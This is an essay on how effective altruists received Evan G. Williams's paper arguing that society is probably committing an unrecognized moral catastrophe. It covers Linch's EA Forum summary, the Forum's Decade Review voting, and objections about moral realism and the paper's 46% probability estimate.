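# How effective altruists received Evan G. Williams's paper on ongoing moral catastrophe

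## Williams's argument and how it reached effective altruists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. They compare problems such as global poverty, factory farming and pandemics to decide which deserve money and work first, and they call this cause prioritization. They debate much of this on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. Readers there vote posts and comments up or down, and the site shows the resulting score as karma.

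In 2015 the philosopher Evan G. Williams, of the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, argued that our society is probably guilty of some very large moral wrong without knowing it, though he did not say which. This is a problem for anyone who ranks known problems, because the worst one might not be on the list. Many effective altruists met the argument through a short outline that Linchuan Zhang, whose Forum name is Linch, posted in August 2019.

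### The paper

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, starts from slavery and the Holocaust, and from the people who carried them out. The victims lost their freedom or their lives. The perpetrators lost what Williams calls their "moral admirability", and he uses the term moral catastrophe for this second kind of loss. Wrongdoing has to meet three conditions to count as one:

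1. It is serious. Where the wrong consists in harming people, the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience.
2. It is large in scale. A single wrongful execution is tragic, but it does not qualify.
3. Many members of the society share the responsibility. Williams has in mind Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced, Germans who backed the Nazis for economic reasons, and anyone who opposed the evil less actively than they should have.

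Williams's argument depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. A relativist can reply that a society living by its own standards is guilty of nothing. Someone else might accept that there are moral facts but hold that innocent mistakes are always morally excused. Williams answers both with the case of a sincere Nazi, who has come to believe through his life experience that he is improving the human condition. Williams thinks sincerity might reduce the punishment he deserves, but his life has still gone terribly wrong morally. It doesn't matter whether the root error is moral (genocide is a fitting punishment) or factual (the victims belong to a conspiracy). Williams doesn't argue the point much further. He says he is writing mainly for fellow realists and assumes it from there on.

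Williams's first argument, the inductive one, begins with the observation that people who did terrible things, such as crusaders, conquistadors, colonial soldiers and men who stoned their daughters for the sake of honor, often seem to have thought well of themselves. Williams admits that he is no historian and that this is largely his impression, but he finds it hard to believe that all of them were pretending. He concludes that people can have horrific moral blind spots, and he argues that nearly every society has had them. He challenges the reader to name one, other than our own, that did without systematic discrimination, unnecessary war or exploitation of foreigners, and routine torture. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilized because they had given up human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people. They could see the moral progress they had made but had no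 way of seeing how much remained. Williams argues that we are in the same position, so we probably have blind spots too.

Williams grants that a generation that finally gets everything right would break the pattern. But he argues that such a generation's parents will most likely have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

The disjunctive argument needs no history, so it also reaches a reader who thinks the modern West unlike every earlier society. Williams asks activists to imagine that all their favorite causes have triumphed. A catastrophe would probably still be going on, he says, because there are so many ways to have one. He sets the bar at about a million victims a year, or something morally comparable, which is roughly the yearly number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Then he lists seven kinds of mistake:

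- We may be wrong about who has moral standing. Perhaps aborting a fetus is as serious as murdering an adult.
- We may know who counts and be wrong about what harms them. Williams cites Richard Dawkins's claim that religious indoctrination can amount to child abuse.
- We may underrate duties other than the duty not to harm. If keeping promises matters about as much, then the more than 800,000 American couples who divorce each year are a serious matter.
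- We may weigh people's claims against one another unfairly, in taxation or affirmative action for instance.
- We may respond to injustice in the wrong way. On Williams's rough calculation, at least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the country jailed people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico.
- We may be wrong about which bad situations are ours to fix. Over a billion people are desperately poor or horribly oppressed, and we could help them much more than we do.
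- We may be wrong about what we owe the future, where the stakes run from billions of happy colonies among the stars to extinction within a few centuries.

Each kind of mistake can also go in more than one direction. If the opponents of abortion are right, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for four decades. If sentience is what matters, and a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, then killing a hundred million pigs a year is about as bad as killing a million people. And if neither fetuses nor animals matter, American culture is wrongly teaching about a million women a year to carry accidental pregnancies to term, which severely disrupts their own plans.

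There may also be mistakes on issues that nobody has raised. In a footnote, Williams gives the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers joining the two halves of the brain. It might let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other, rather than unite the halves in a single consciousness. America would then hold 300 million slaves whom nobody has noticed. He doesn't claim that this is likely. He needs only that such possibilities, each improbable, add up, and using deliberately cautious numbers he puts the chance of having avoided all of them at 46%. He thinks the only way to avoid this conclusion is to find a general reason why moral catastrophes cannot happen, such as the falsity of moral realism.

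### The two remedies

Williams rejects two ways for a society to respond to wrongs it cannot identify. One is to hedge against each suspected wrong. The other is to do as little as possible so as to harm as few people as possible. A society that did this would fail in its duties to help others, and it would never learn anything, so each generation would be as ignorant as the last. His own proposal starts from the premise that, to end any catastrophe, people must first recognize what they are doing wrong and then be able to stop.

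Recognizing a moral catastrophe calls for faster intellectual progress, in science as well as ethics. Suppose it is always wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily. A philosopher who knows this can't save a dolphin unless a scientist has found that dolphins are self-aware and an engineer has designed a net that spares them. The three have to talk to one another, and then their conclusion has to reach the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them. Williams doubts that it would, because large parts of the American public and its elected legislature still reject evolution and human-caused climate change, even though scientists largely agree on both. Experts in ethics have not reached that level of agreement.

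How much should a society pay for faster progress? Here the paper becomes radical. It was worth fighting wars to end slavery and to stop the Holocaust. If the unrecognized catastrophe is of similar size, Williams reasons, ending it sooner is worth sacrifices on the scale of a war. He gives examples to consider, provided there is reason to think they would work:

- living more austerely, to free money for science and education;
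- giving up some privacy, so that researchers can collect more social and psychological data;
- turning medicine toward keeping people productive, and away from prolonging the lives or easing the suffering of the old and dying;
- turning schools toward the most talented children, and away from getting every mediocre student into college.

Williams says he would not recommend any of this for the recognized benefits of progress alone; his case depends on the benefits that are still unrecognized. He notes that antebellum Southerners correctly predicted that abolition would damage their economy, but were wrong to think this could outweigh ending slavery.

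The second remedy is flexibility. A poor society can't afford a large change. Even if vegan farming proved more efficient in the long run, half a million American meat workers would have to retrain first. So Williams wants societies to save for moral emergencies the way they stockpile for military ones. Flexibility also depends on physical design. Many American towns are navigable only by car, and if people ever found a moral reason to give up private cars, they would have to rebuild those towns almost entirely.

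Law can be just as rigid. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, since they might be wrong. He objects more mildly to Prohibition, which Congress wrote into the Constitution instead of seeking the power to control alcohol by ordinary law. As a result, later majorities with more experience of the ban could not simply repeal it. Williams prefers sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it.

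Williams concedes at the end that a society that has only prepared to end a catastrophe has not ended it and is still guilty. He also concedes that the preparations might themselves be wrong if they take away enough freedom and happiness, and that later generations might have to undo them. He thinks they may be justified anyway, and compares the situation to that of a man who feels himself sliding toward murder and is obliged to seek psychiatric help now, though he has not yet hurt anyone.

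### From the paper to the outline

Williams had some contact with the circles around effective altruism before the paper came out. In his acknowledgments, he thanks the philosophers Larry Temkin and Jeff McMahan and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that worked on risks to humanity's survival. He cites three works by Peter Singer and two by Nick Bostrom, both widely read among effective altruists. But he doesn't say what the institute did for him, and none of this shows that anyone in the movement took up the paper in 2015.

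Linch (2019) writes in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* that he had made an outline of Williams's paper a few years earlier for a local discussion group. People shared it online, someone suggested he make it more widely known, and he posted it to the Forum on 2 August 2019. He urged readers with enough time to read the paper itself.

Linch's outline takes five to eight minutes to read, compared with about thirty for the paper, and follows Williams's order closely. It keeps the three conditions, the sincere Nazi, both arguments, the rejection of hedging, the dolphins, the two remedies and the two closing concessions. Linch mostly cuts detail, some of which mattered to the argument.

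The most important omission from Linch's outline is Williams's list of sacrifices. Linch writes that finding out what we are doing wrong is worth "substantial material investment and societal loss", which is accurate but much easier to agree with than a specific sacrifice such as less care for the dying. The outline reduces the Corwin Amendment, Prohibition and the sunset clauses to a remark that constitutional amendments are suspect. Without the examples, a reader could take this to mean the opposite of what Williams meant, since amending a constitution sounds like a way of changing a society. The translator of the undated Japanese version seems to have seen the problem, because they explain that governing by constitutional amendment tends to make a society inflexible. The outline also leaves out the car-only towns and the footnote about two minds in one brain, which was Williams's only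 worked example of a wrong that nobody has thought of.

Linch adds three remarks under his initials, LZ. He notes that the 46% figure assumes independence, as Williams also says. He offers complex systems as another example of inflexibility and mentions the book *Antifragile*. He also doubts the proposal to save for moral emergencies. An individual can save by investing, and a government can save by buying other governments' debt or investing in the private sector, but Linch can't see how the world as a whole can save. Four years later, a commenter, JoeThePorcupine, replied that private investors hold much government debt and that governments could save by keeping their own debt low.

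Other changes carry no initials, and a reader of the outline alone would credit them to Williams. Some are harmless, like the Aztecs and the caliphates among the conquerors. Others shift the argument a little:

- Where Williams worries that we neglect a real duty, the keeping of promises, Linch worries that we spend resources on false duties, as the crusaders did.
- Williams's category of responding wrongly to injustice, with its prisoners, becomes the risk of being wrong about "how to prioritize different fixes". That is close to the language of cause prioritization.
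- The category about weighing people's claims against one another, with taxation and affirmative action, disappears.
- "Borders", "natalism" and "existential risk" come in as examples.
- Williams says that extreme measures "may be justified" in the short run. Linch says that preparing is still worth doing.

None of the changes misrepresents the paper's main claim, but together they bring the paper closer to the concerns of an EA discussion group and remove the passages most likely to cause arguments there.

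### Uptake on the Forum

The first replies were about the format. On 3 August 2019 the user Jsevillamol gave the post a strong upvote to encourage more summaries, which he said let him grasp papers he would otherwise never read. The same day Aaron Gertler welcomed summaries on the Forum's behalf but asked whether Linch had considered copying the text into the post. Linch had posted only a link to a Google document, and Gertler had the impression that posts draw more discussion when readers don't have to click away, though he said he had no strong evidence for this. Linch replied that he had tried, but the formatting had come out unreadable. He took Gertler's advice to put "(Summary)" in the title. The post now carries the full text.

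The most substantial early response came from Ikaxas, a user since renamed Vaughn Papenhausen, who was about to start graduate school in philosophy and wanted to design an introductory ethics course around the paper. Students would begin with Williams's concept of moral catastrophe, then consider how likely some of the wrongs in his disjunctive argument are to be real. Further units might cover historical catastrophes, the psychology of evil, moral uncertainty, and whether someone who rejects moral realism can escape the argument.

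Papenhausen also sketched two assignments. In one, students would pick the catastrophe on Williams's list that they find least plausible, imagine that in five years they have come to believe in it, and write the paper that would convince their present selves. In the other, each student would propose a catastrophe that Williams doesn't mention and argue honestly for or against it. If far more than half the class argued against their own candidates, the teacher would ask what bias might explain it. This would test the inductive argument's implication that people judge their own society too leniently, though not conclusively, because most of the students' candidates might not be catastrophes. Linch offered his group's discussion sheets and asked to see the syllabus. Papenhausen promised to send it, but never posted one under the outline.

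The post's score has kept rising. An older, undated copy of the Forum shows 112 karma and 13 comments. By May 2026 the post had 169 karma and 21 comments, and by August it had 173 karma. This may be partly because people kept sending newcomers to it. In June 2022, *Intro to moral philosophy*, by the user Lizka (2022), put the outline first in a reading sequence of eight posts.

Reading programs probably brought the outline a larger audience. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, an undated syllabus for an eight-session course, requires the outline for a session on "radical empathy" and lists Williams's paper as optional further reading. EA NUS's *Intro Programme Syllabus*, from the group at the National University of Singapore, copies this arrangement. An earlier student program, the Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's *Introductory Fellowship* of fall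 2021, instead recommended the paper itself, a thirty-minute read, without requiring it, in a week on expanding the moral circle.

In all three programs, the argument appears alongside readings on animals. The session the Centre designed also asks students to write to an imagined friend from the past who is complicit in slavery or the oppression of women, and to try to change the friend's mind. The exercise is a good way to feel the force of the inductive argument, but placing the argument among readings on animals narrows Williams's point. Mistakes about moral standing are one of the seven kinds he describes, and he asked readers to set aside the catastrophes they already believed in. A student who reads the outline between an essay on radical empathy and an excerpt from Singer's *Animal Liberation* could easily conclude that the hidden catastrophe is factory farming.

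The paper also has its own Forum page, but the date on it is misleading. An account named EA Handbook (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, posted the abstract with a link. The page is dated 7 February 2015, ten days after the journal accepted the paper and four years before the outline, but the link goes to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers that opened to the public only in November 2015. Somebody may have changed the link later, but more likely somebody backdated the post to match the paper. The same account, EA Handbook (2022), in *More to explore on 'Radical Empathy'*, listed the paper in July 2022 as the full text of "the required article", so the link post may well date from about then. The link post had 17 karma, a tenth of the outline's score.

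Some readers have since gone beyond the outline to the paper itself. A later essay on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, also titled *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* and subtitled "Maybe the best paper ever", quotes Williams directly and never mentions Linch. Its author cross-posted it to the EA Forum.

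## The summary in the EA Forum's Decade Review

On 1 December 2021 the EA Forum's staff opened the Decade Review, a vote on everything published on the Forum before 2021. Linch's outline, by then more than two years old, entered the Review, but Williams's paper did not.

### How the Review worked

Karma already measured how many people liked a post when it came out, but the organizers wanted to know which posts had proved useful in the years since. Gertler and Addison (2021), in *Effective Altruism*, announced three stages for the review, modeled on those of LessWrong, a related discussion site whose team had devised the format and written much of the code.

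In the first stage, from 1 to 14 December, users nominated posts by voting on them. Anyone who had opened a Forum account before 1 December could vote, and longtime readers without an account could open one and ask for access by email. A vote could be 1, 4 or 9, either positive or negative. The organizers suggested a 1 for a post the voter had found valuable, a 4 for one that had changed how they thought or acted, and a 9 for timeless writing that almost everyone should read. One positive vote was enough to nominate a post, and negative votes could not undo the nomination. Authors could not vote on their own posts.

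Users nominated 592 of the more than 4,000 posts on the Forum. Commenting on the announcement, IanDavidMoss asked for past winners of the Forum's regular prize to go through automatically. Gertler replied that if no user thought to nominate a prizewinner, it probably hadn't had much impact after the fact. That seems right, but a nomination is much weaker evidence that a post did have an impact, because it took only one person.

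In the second stage, users wrote reviews, which appeared as marked comments under the posts. The organizers suggested discussing how a post had been useful, whether it was true and whether it had held up. Only posts with at least one review could go on to the final vote. In *Decade Review update*, on 6 January 2022, Addison (2022) counted only 61 reviewed posts and asked for more reviews. He thought reviews were essential for getting people to reconsider old posts rather than rely on their original karma. He later moved the deadline from 11 to 15 January, and the number of reviewed posts reached 145, about a quarter of those nominated.

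Which posts survived depended a good deal on who found time to write reviews. A copy of the EA Forum's voting dashboard, made when it listed 137 reviewed posts, shows the ten newest reviews. In at least three of them, a co-CEO of the research organization Rethink Priorities disclosed having supervised some of the work under review.

The final vote ran until 1 February. It used a version of quadratic voting, in which stronger votes use disproportionately more of a voter's points. According to LessWrong's guide to the same system, *2020 Review*, a vote of strength *n* uses (*n*² + *n*)/2 points. Each voter had 500 points.

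| Strength of vote | Cost in points | Cost per unit of strength | Number of such votes 500 points would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 9 | 45 | 5 | 11 |

People could go over the 500-point budget, but the system then weakened all their votes. For example, a user who gave a 9 to twenty posts would use 900 points, or 45 per vote. The system would divide each vote's points by 900/500, or 1.8, leaving 25. It would then use the voting formula in reverse to convert those 25 points into a vote of about 6.6.

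Few voters could have known this at the start, because Gertler and Addison said only that votes would lose influence once a user passed a certain total, and promised figures later. EdoArad noticed that a 9 seemed to count as nine votes of 1, whereas in ordinary quadratic voting nine points would give a vote a strength of only three. Charles He explained that the system calculated the costs afterward, without showing them to voters.

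The results caused more confusion. *Results from the First Decade Review* (Lizka, 2022) announced $10,000 in prizes for posts and $2,500 for reviews on 13 May 2022, and linked to a spreadsheet of the votes. Ben Pace commented that he didn't know what weighting the spreadsheet used, so the ordering felt "monkeyed-with". Charles He, who said he had looked at it for 45 seconds, concluded that the final score was twice the score from users with more than 1,000 karma plus the score from everyone else. He called the formula "convoluted and not super clearly documented". Pace then found the same calculation by highlighting the spreadsheet's cells, and made his own version ranked by high-karma users' votes alone.

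Two days after the results, MichaelDickens (2020) argued in *MichaelDickens's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts begun that year, that voters overrate cool ideas and underrate technical work that might change someone's priorities. His example of a cool idea was "Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)", which came second. He liked the post but couldn't see it changing anyone's important decisions. A study of how intensely different species feel pleasure and pain came 35th with a third as many votes, although it could well change which animals people try to help. He thought this happened because a post that helps many readers a little is easier to like than one that helps a few readers a lot. If he was right, a high place in the Review is better evidence that many people liked a post than that it influenced their decisions. The outline is a short, general argument, the sort of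 post that would have benefited from this tendency.

### Linch reviews his own post

Linch posted his review on 15 December 2021, the day the second stage began. Since he couldn't vote for the outline, somebody else must have nominated it. His review made it eligible for the final vote. No one else appears to have reviewed it, since the next new comment in the thread dates from January 2023.

So the outline could have reached the final vote with the approval of only its author and one anonymous voter, though many more people may have voted for it. Its karma is better evidence that many readers liked it, but the organizers set up the Review because liking a post is different from finding it useful.

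Authors could review their own posts. Zach Stein-Perlman had asked the organizers to allow this so that authors could say what they now thought of their old work. Lizka gave at least five of the thirteen prizes for reviews to people who had reviewed their own posts, but Linch's review didn't win one.

In it, Linch wrote that he had considered Williams's paper one of the most important in cause prioritization and still broadly did. The paper doesn't rank any causes, but his view makes sense if learning that the list of causes is probably missing something enormous matters as much as ranking the known ones. To explain his view, he pointed to an answer he had written six days earlier, which included at least four points from the paper that he found "nontrivial, interesting, and hard to refute". He also said he would make the outline more opinionated if he wrote it again, mainly because he disagreed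 with Williams about the importance of fast moral progress.

Linch had known the paper for years by then, and he wasn't simply promoting his own post, since he spent part of the review arguing that someone else deserved the credit. But he didn't mention any donation, career or research project that had changed because of the paper. Some other reviewers did describe effects of this kind. Kit Harris, who helped launch a grantmaking program on nuclear security, spent about two days checking a series of posts on nuclear war by Luisa Rodriguez against rougher models of his own. He reported that one of the posts had helped convince him that nuclear weapons alone were extremely unlikely to make civilization collapse everywhere, and that this affected which risks to prioritize. Linch's review is useful evidence that a well-informed person thinks highly of Williams's argument, but it gives little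 evidence that the argument affected anyone's work.

Linch also found it "weird" that his outline was in the Review instead of the paper, though he wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that more effective altruists had read the outline than the paper. He vaguely felt that Williams should get much more credit, and proposed that effective altruists "give him a prize or something", or perhaps help him find research areas with more impact. The second idea is an odd reward, because Williams had already written what Linch considered one of the most important papers in the field without such help.

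That prize did not come from the Review. The summary is not among the fourteen posts that shared the $10,000, nor is it in the EA Forum's official collection, *Winners of the First Decade Review*. No record of it placing turned up.

### Singer's article and Williams's paper

Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", one of the fourteen winners, entered as a link post to the original article, which is how Linch would have preferred Williams's paper to enter. Singer's article, published in 1972, argues that people in rich countries cannot justify how they respond to famine abroad, and that they have to change their way of life as well as their moral ideas. It is a founding text for many effective altruists. Stein-Perlman made the link post, which the Forum dates 1 March 1972, decades before the site existed.

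Organizers Gertler and Addison had asked users to crosspost good writing from elsewhere, and offered to backdate each crosspost to its original publication so that it would be eligible. Stein-Perlman, like Linch, could then review the post but not vote for it. He called the piece Singer's signature article and one of the most influential ever published in ethics. It won $500. Lizka announced the prize under Singer's name and thanked Stein-Perlman for the link. Max_Daniel joked in the comments that the entry in last place looked promising, and asked whether this Peter Singer might like to sign up for an introductory EA fellowship.

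Williams's paper was eligible on the same terms. When a user called tessa asked about academic papers, Gertler answered that they were great to crosspost, and that a link and an abstract would do for a paywalled one. Williams's paper was free to read, but nobody posted it in time. Jonas Vollmer, who thought the Forum had too much discussion of the EA community and too little research, listed more than two dozen outside works he would like to see there. Tessa posted several of them, and Addison later treated her posting as a nomination for three that nobody had voted for. Williams's paper wasn't on Vollmer's list. The Forum's team had already crossposted almost all of the Future of Humanity Institute's papers, but Williams didn't work there, so his paper wouldn't have been included.

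The EA Forum's page on the Review lists nineteen of the crossposts, including Singer's article and a paper by Nick Bostrom on existential risk, but not Williams's paper. The separate link post of Williams's paper, whose date of February 2015 is doubtful, has no comments and therefore no review, so it can't have reached the final vote even if it was already on the Forum.

Singer's prize doesn't show that Williams's paper would have won one too. Singer's article had been famous for decades, and most voters probably had an opinion of it before the Review began. Williams's paper was six years old, and if Linch's guess was right, many of the people who knew its argument had never opened it.

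Stein-Perlman's link post added nothing to Singer's text, so a vote for it was a vote for Singer. But a vote for Linch's outline could have been for Williams's argument or for Linch's work in summarizing it. Jsevillamol had upvoted the outline in 2019 for that work.

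## Objections to the claim that a catastrophe is probable

Nobody who replied to Linch's outline in August 2019 disputed that a moral catastrophe is probably under way. Objections either appeared later, in comments from 2023 and under an essay that apparently dates from 2025, or came from outside the Forum.

### Moral realism

In December 2023 a commenter named Moral_Relativist objected to the line in Linch's outline about needing a marketplace of ideas "where true ideas win out". The commenter thought this was bound to fail because people will never agree on which ideas are true, or even on whether any are. This is an objection to Williams's remedy. It does little to weaken the claim that we are guilty of something, because if there are moral facts, lasting disagreement about them means that many people are wrong about them.

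A much more damaging objection is that there is nothing to get wrong. A LessWrong reader raised it in a comment on a repost of the essay about Williams that Bentham's Bulldog wrote for Bentham's Newsletter. The reader wrote that people a century from now may look back at 2025 and see moral catastrophes, but that "there's no one true reference frame" from which to judge. The reader also used the inductive argument against people who condemn today's practices. Every age believes it has worked out what is good, the reader argued, and someone today who calls a practice obviously bad, without trying to challenge that belief, is doing the same thing.

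The historical record can't show by itself that past societies were wrong, which is a real problem for Williams's induction. If moral opinion simply drifted, as accents do, with no truth to approach, each generation would find its ancestors' values appalling and could expect its descendants to feel the same way about its own. History might then look much as it does now, even though no generation had made a mistake. Williams therefore has to supply the judgment that past societies were wrong.

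Williams supports that judgment with the example of a sincere Nazi, whose life he calls, morally speaking, "spectacularly unsuccessful" whatever the man believed. A committed relativist can still condemn the Nazi by her own standards, as strongly as she likes, and deny only that he broke a standard that applied to them both. Most people will find that denial hard to accept, but the example can't show that it is false. Williams acknowledges this when he addresses the paper to fellow realists.

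Max_Daniel (2020), in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, asked the Forum what important new ideas had come since 2015 from research into how to do the most good, especially for the long-run future. Linch gave Williams's argument as his answer in December 2021, and later mentioned that answer in his review. He wrote that if realism is broadly true, we are "almost certainly" guilty of large atrocities without knowing it, which is stronger than Williams's "probably". He added that the paper had substantially affected how he saw the demands of morality, although he wasn't a realist himself. He didn't explain how it could do that for someone who rejects its main premise.

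Some of the mistakes on Williams's list are factual. Suppose a society already condemns enslaving conscious beings, and every brain turns out to contain a second, subordinate mind. That society would be doing something terrible by its own standards, whether or not any moral claim is true independently of what people think.

The sincere Nazi shows the limit of this reasoning. If his root error is his belief in a conspiracy, he may well be failing by his own standards, since he would presumably object to killing innocent people. But if it is his belief that genocide is a fitting punishment, he might have no facts wrong, and we need realism or something close to it to say that he is mistaken. Without realism, the argument therefore covers only wrongs that we would recognize if we knew more. Linch may have had something like this in mind when he wrote in the outline that the argument assumes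 moral objectivism "or a close approximation".

In another comment in the LessWrong thread, someone went further than relativism and claimed that an evil nobody perceives does not exist, and that drawing attention to it only adds to the world's suffering. This argument does not apply to slavery, because its victims perceived the evil.

A realist can still object that morality always excuses innocent mistakes, a view that Williams attributes to the philosopher Zimmerman. This objection should matter less to effective altruists than to people whose main concern is their own guilt. Excusing the perpetrators does not help the victims, and someone who wants to do the most good would still want to find and end the wrong.

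### Whether our society is different

Four months before Linch posted his outline, the legal scholar John Danaher (2019) argued in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* that the induction's weakest point is its assumption that the present will be like the past. He thinks its claim about past societies is secure, because past generations left writings and testimony. A relativist might refuse to judge them and a moral conservative might take their side, but he doubts that either could do so credibly about slavery or genocide. The present might be different if we had finally arrived at a complete understanding of morality, but Danaher says it would be the height of arrogance to assume that we have, when many of us are regularly unsure whether to give more to charity, eat meat or favor our families over strangers. In their chapter *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*,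 the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell likewise call it extremely implausible that human beings can now discern all the moral facts.

A critic of Williams doesn't have to claim perfect knowledge, only that our remaining mistakes are too small, or have too few victims, to count as catastrophes. There is also some evidence that we have improved in relevant ways. Modern liberal societies at least officially condemn the discrimination, unnecessary war and routine torture that Williams sees in nearly every other society. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that life expectancy and incomes have risen greatly in many Southeast Asian countries, though a society can improve many people's lives and still treat others terribly.

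Williams replies that hundreds of generations have thought they had the right values, and that it is "un-Copernican" to assume that ours is the first to be right. He thinks this assumption is even more naive for us than it was for the Romans, who lived on something of a plateau, while our society and technology are changing faster and faster. The comparison only partly supports his reply. Rapid change is a good reason to doubt that our values have settled, but it also makes us unlike the Romans, which weakens the premise that the present will be like the past.

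The induction would be more convincing if whatever caused the old catastrophes were still at work. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of them happened because people's moral circle (the set of beings whose interests they take into account) was too small. BenZusha, commenting under Linch's outline in August 2025, blamed human egoism, which he thought also drives causes that people consider altruistic. A LessWrong commenter speculated that societies without evils may have died out because of their virtues. The commenter meant this as a reason to leave existing practices alone, but if true, it would strengthen the induction, because our society has survived too.

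Bentham's Bulldog also has an argument that doesn't depend on a resemblance to Rome. People did not reflect before building the first factory farm, and he thinks they generally do little moral reflection before taking hugely consequential actions. If so, we have no particular reason to expect acceptable results. The fact that nothing we do strikes us as monstrous isn't reassuring either, since according to him, we have no record of anyone proposing to abolish slavery in the first several thousand years of civilization. This argument seems a better answer to the critic than Williams's point about timing, because we can check how our own institutions make decisions.

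Some readers may accept all this about their society but exempt themselves. Linch warned against this in his answer to Max_Daniel on the Forum. He wrote that "enlightened vegan cosmopolitan longtermists" (longtermists give great weight to the distant future) might believe they see all the moral flaws other people miss, but that this kind of belief has a really bad historical track record.

### The 46% calculation

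Williams's figure for the disjunctive argument depends on treating the possible mistakes as independent. He supposes that we are 95% confident in each of fifteen propositions, such as that legal abortion is not catastrophic and that the high incarceration rate is not, and that learning the truth about one would not change our confidence in the others. The chance that all fifteen are true is then 0.95^15, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe.

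Linch's note in the outline, "Assumes independence", doesn't say what happens if the assumption is false. The answer can be very different. In every row of this table, each practice taken alone is still 95% likely to be acceptable:

| How the fifteen possible errors are related | Chance that all fifteen practices are acceptable | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each excludes all the others | 25% | 75% |
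| Seven pairs of opposites and one single error, otherwise independent | 45% | 55% |
| All independent | 46% | 54% |
| Five groups of three that stand or fall together, the groups independent | 77% | 23% |
| All stand or fall together | 95% | 5% |

The 25% comes from adding the chances of error. If no two errors can occur together, the chance of at least one is fifteen times 5%, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of none. If one question settles all fifteen cases, there is only a single 5% risk. Any other relationship between the errors gives a chance of at least one between 5% and 75%. Danaher illustrates the method by adding probabilities, but the 54% he reports comes from multiplying, as Williams does.

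Williams argues that his figures are conservative. He expects a full list to have far more than fifteen items, some much more likely than 5%, and he notes that many of the errors exclude one another. For example, we can't be punishing criminals both more harshly than they deserve and more leniently than their victims deserve. But such exclusions mostly come in pairs, and the table shows that pairing off fourteen of the fifteen errors raises the probability of a catastrophe by only about one percentage point. Shared causes can lower it by much more, and Williams says almost nothing about them.

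Two of the twelve candidates that Bentham's Bulldog lists, declining birth rates and child-bearing, are close to opposites. Factory farming, animal slaughter and wild animal suffering all depend heavily on how much animals matter, and abortion and the natural deaths of fetuses both depend on the status of a fetus. He says that even a 90% chance of avoiding each candidate would leave low odds of avoiding them all. Those odds would be about 28% if the candidates were independent, but they clearly aren't, so there are fewer than twelve separate risks.

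The dispute over moral realism also affects the probability, because most of the items share the assumption that there are moral facts. Lukas Gloor, who also replied to Max_Daniel, suggested that moral uncertainty is in tension with confident moral realism. If a reader thinks realism is 80% likely and that Williams's numbers hold only if it is true, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 54% to 43%, leaving aside the factual mistakes that don't require realism. The reader would have to be at least 93% sure of realism to keep the chance above 50%.

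A LessWrong commenter objected to estimating the probability of a catastrophe by listing possible evils, asking for a percentage for each and combining the answers. The commenter argued that people are bad at estimating small probabilities and don't lower their estimates enough as the possibilities become more specific, so anyone can produce a high total by naming enough evils. Someone replied that the list wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and that with twelve independent evils, being about 94% confident on average that we are avoiding each one would still leave a one-in-two chance that we are committing at least one. The commenter answered that the objection didn't depend on the number twelve.

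The separate probabilities can add up to more than the total whenever more than one of the evils could be real at once, so the commenter was wrong on that point. But the main complaint stands. Danaher compares the argument to death, where each particular cause is unlikely but the chance of dying from at least one is high. With death, however, we already know the total, and we have statistics for the separate causes. Williams has neither, and the 5% is only an illustration. To people who would choose a lower number, Danaher replies that enough small risks still add up, which is true, but it takes many more of them. At 1% each, 15 independent risks give a 14% chance of catastrophe, and it takes 69 to pass one half.

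The disjunctive argument still has some value, because the probability that at least one item on the list is a catastrophe can't be lower than the probability of the most likely item. Someone who gives factory farming a 60% chance of being catastrophic doesn't need the other fourteen. Bentham's Bulldog is in roughly this position, since he says he believes in the possibility of an ongoing catastrophe mostly because he believes in an actual one. But Williams wants to persuade people about what would remain after their favorite causes had won, and the estimates for those remaining items should be lower and harder to defend.

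JoeThePorcupine, who mostly agreed with the outline, thought the remaining wrongs were more likely to concern nonhuman beings. He reasoned that people spend much more time on human well-being, so a catastrophe with human victims would be less likely to go unnoticed, though still very possible. History partly contradicts this, since slave-owners saw their slaves every day and did not recognize the wrong. If he is right, fifteen equal risks are a poor model, because many of the most likely wrongs would depend on the single question of how much nonhuman minds matter. The total probability of a catastrophe would then be closer to the probability of being wrong about that question, but many effective altruists put that probability far above 5%.

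Danaher accepts both of Williams's arguments and asks how much uncertainty they leave us with. If we could be wrong about anything, in any direction, Williams's remedies are as risky as everything else. A freer marketplace of moral ideas could spread errors people are already biased toward. Moral revolutionaries could more easily lead a more flexible society into disaster, and Danaher regards rigid constitutions as partly a defense against them. He calls uncertainty on this scale "paralysing". If some moral knowledge is secure instead, he expects people to cling to it and accept only cautious reforms. His own candidate for secure moral knowledge is negative utilitarianism, on which reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. He thinks we know more about what causes suffering than about what causes joy.

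Williams has to take the second option, because his inductive argument starts from confidence that slavery, conquest and torture were wrong. Without that confidence, he has no record of past errors to extrapolate from. The same confidence should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that we are badly wrong about practices that closely resemble those cases. It helps much less in deciding how much a fetus, a pig or a person not yet born matters.

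## What readers concluded about causes and moral uncertainty

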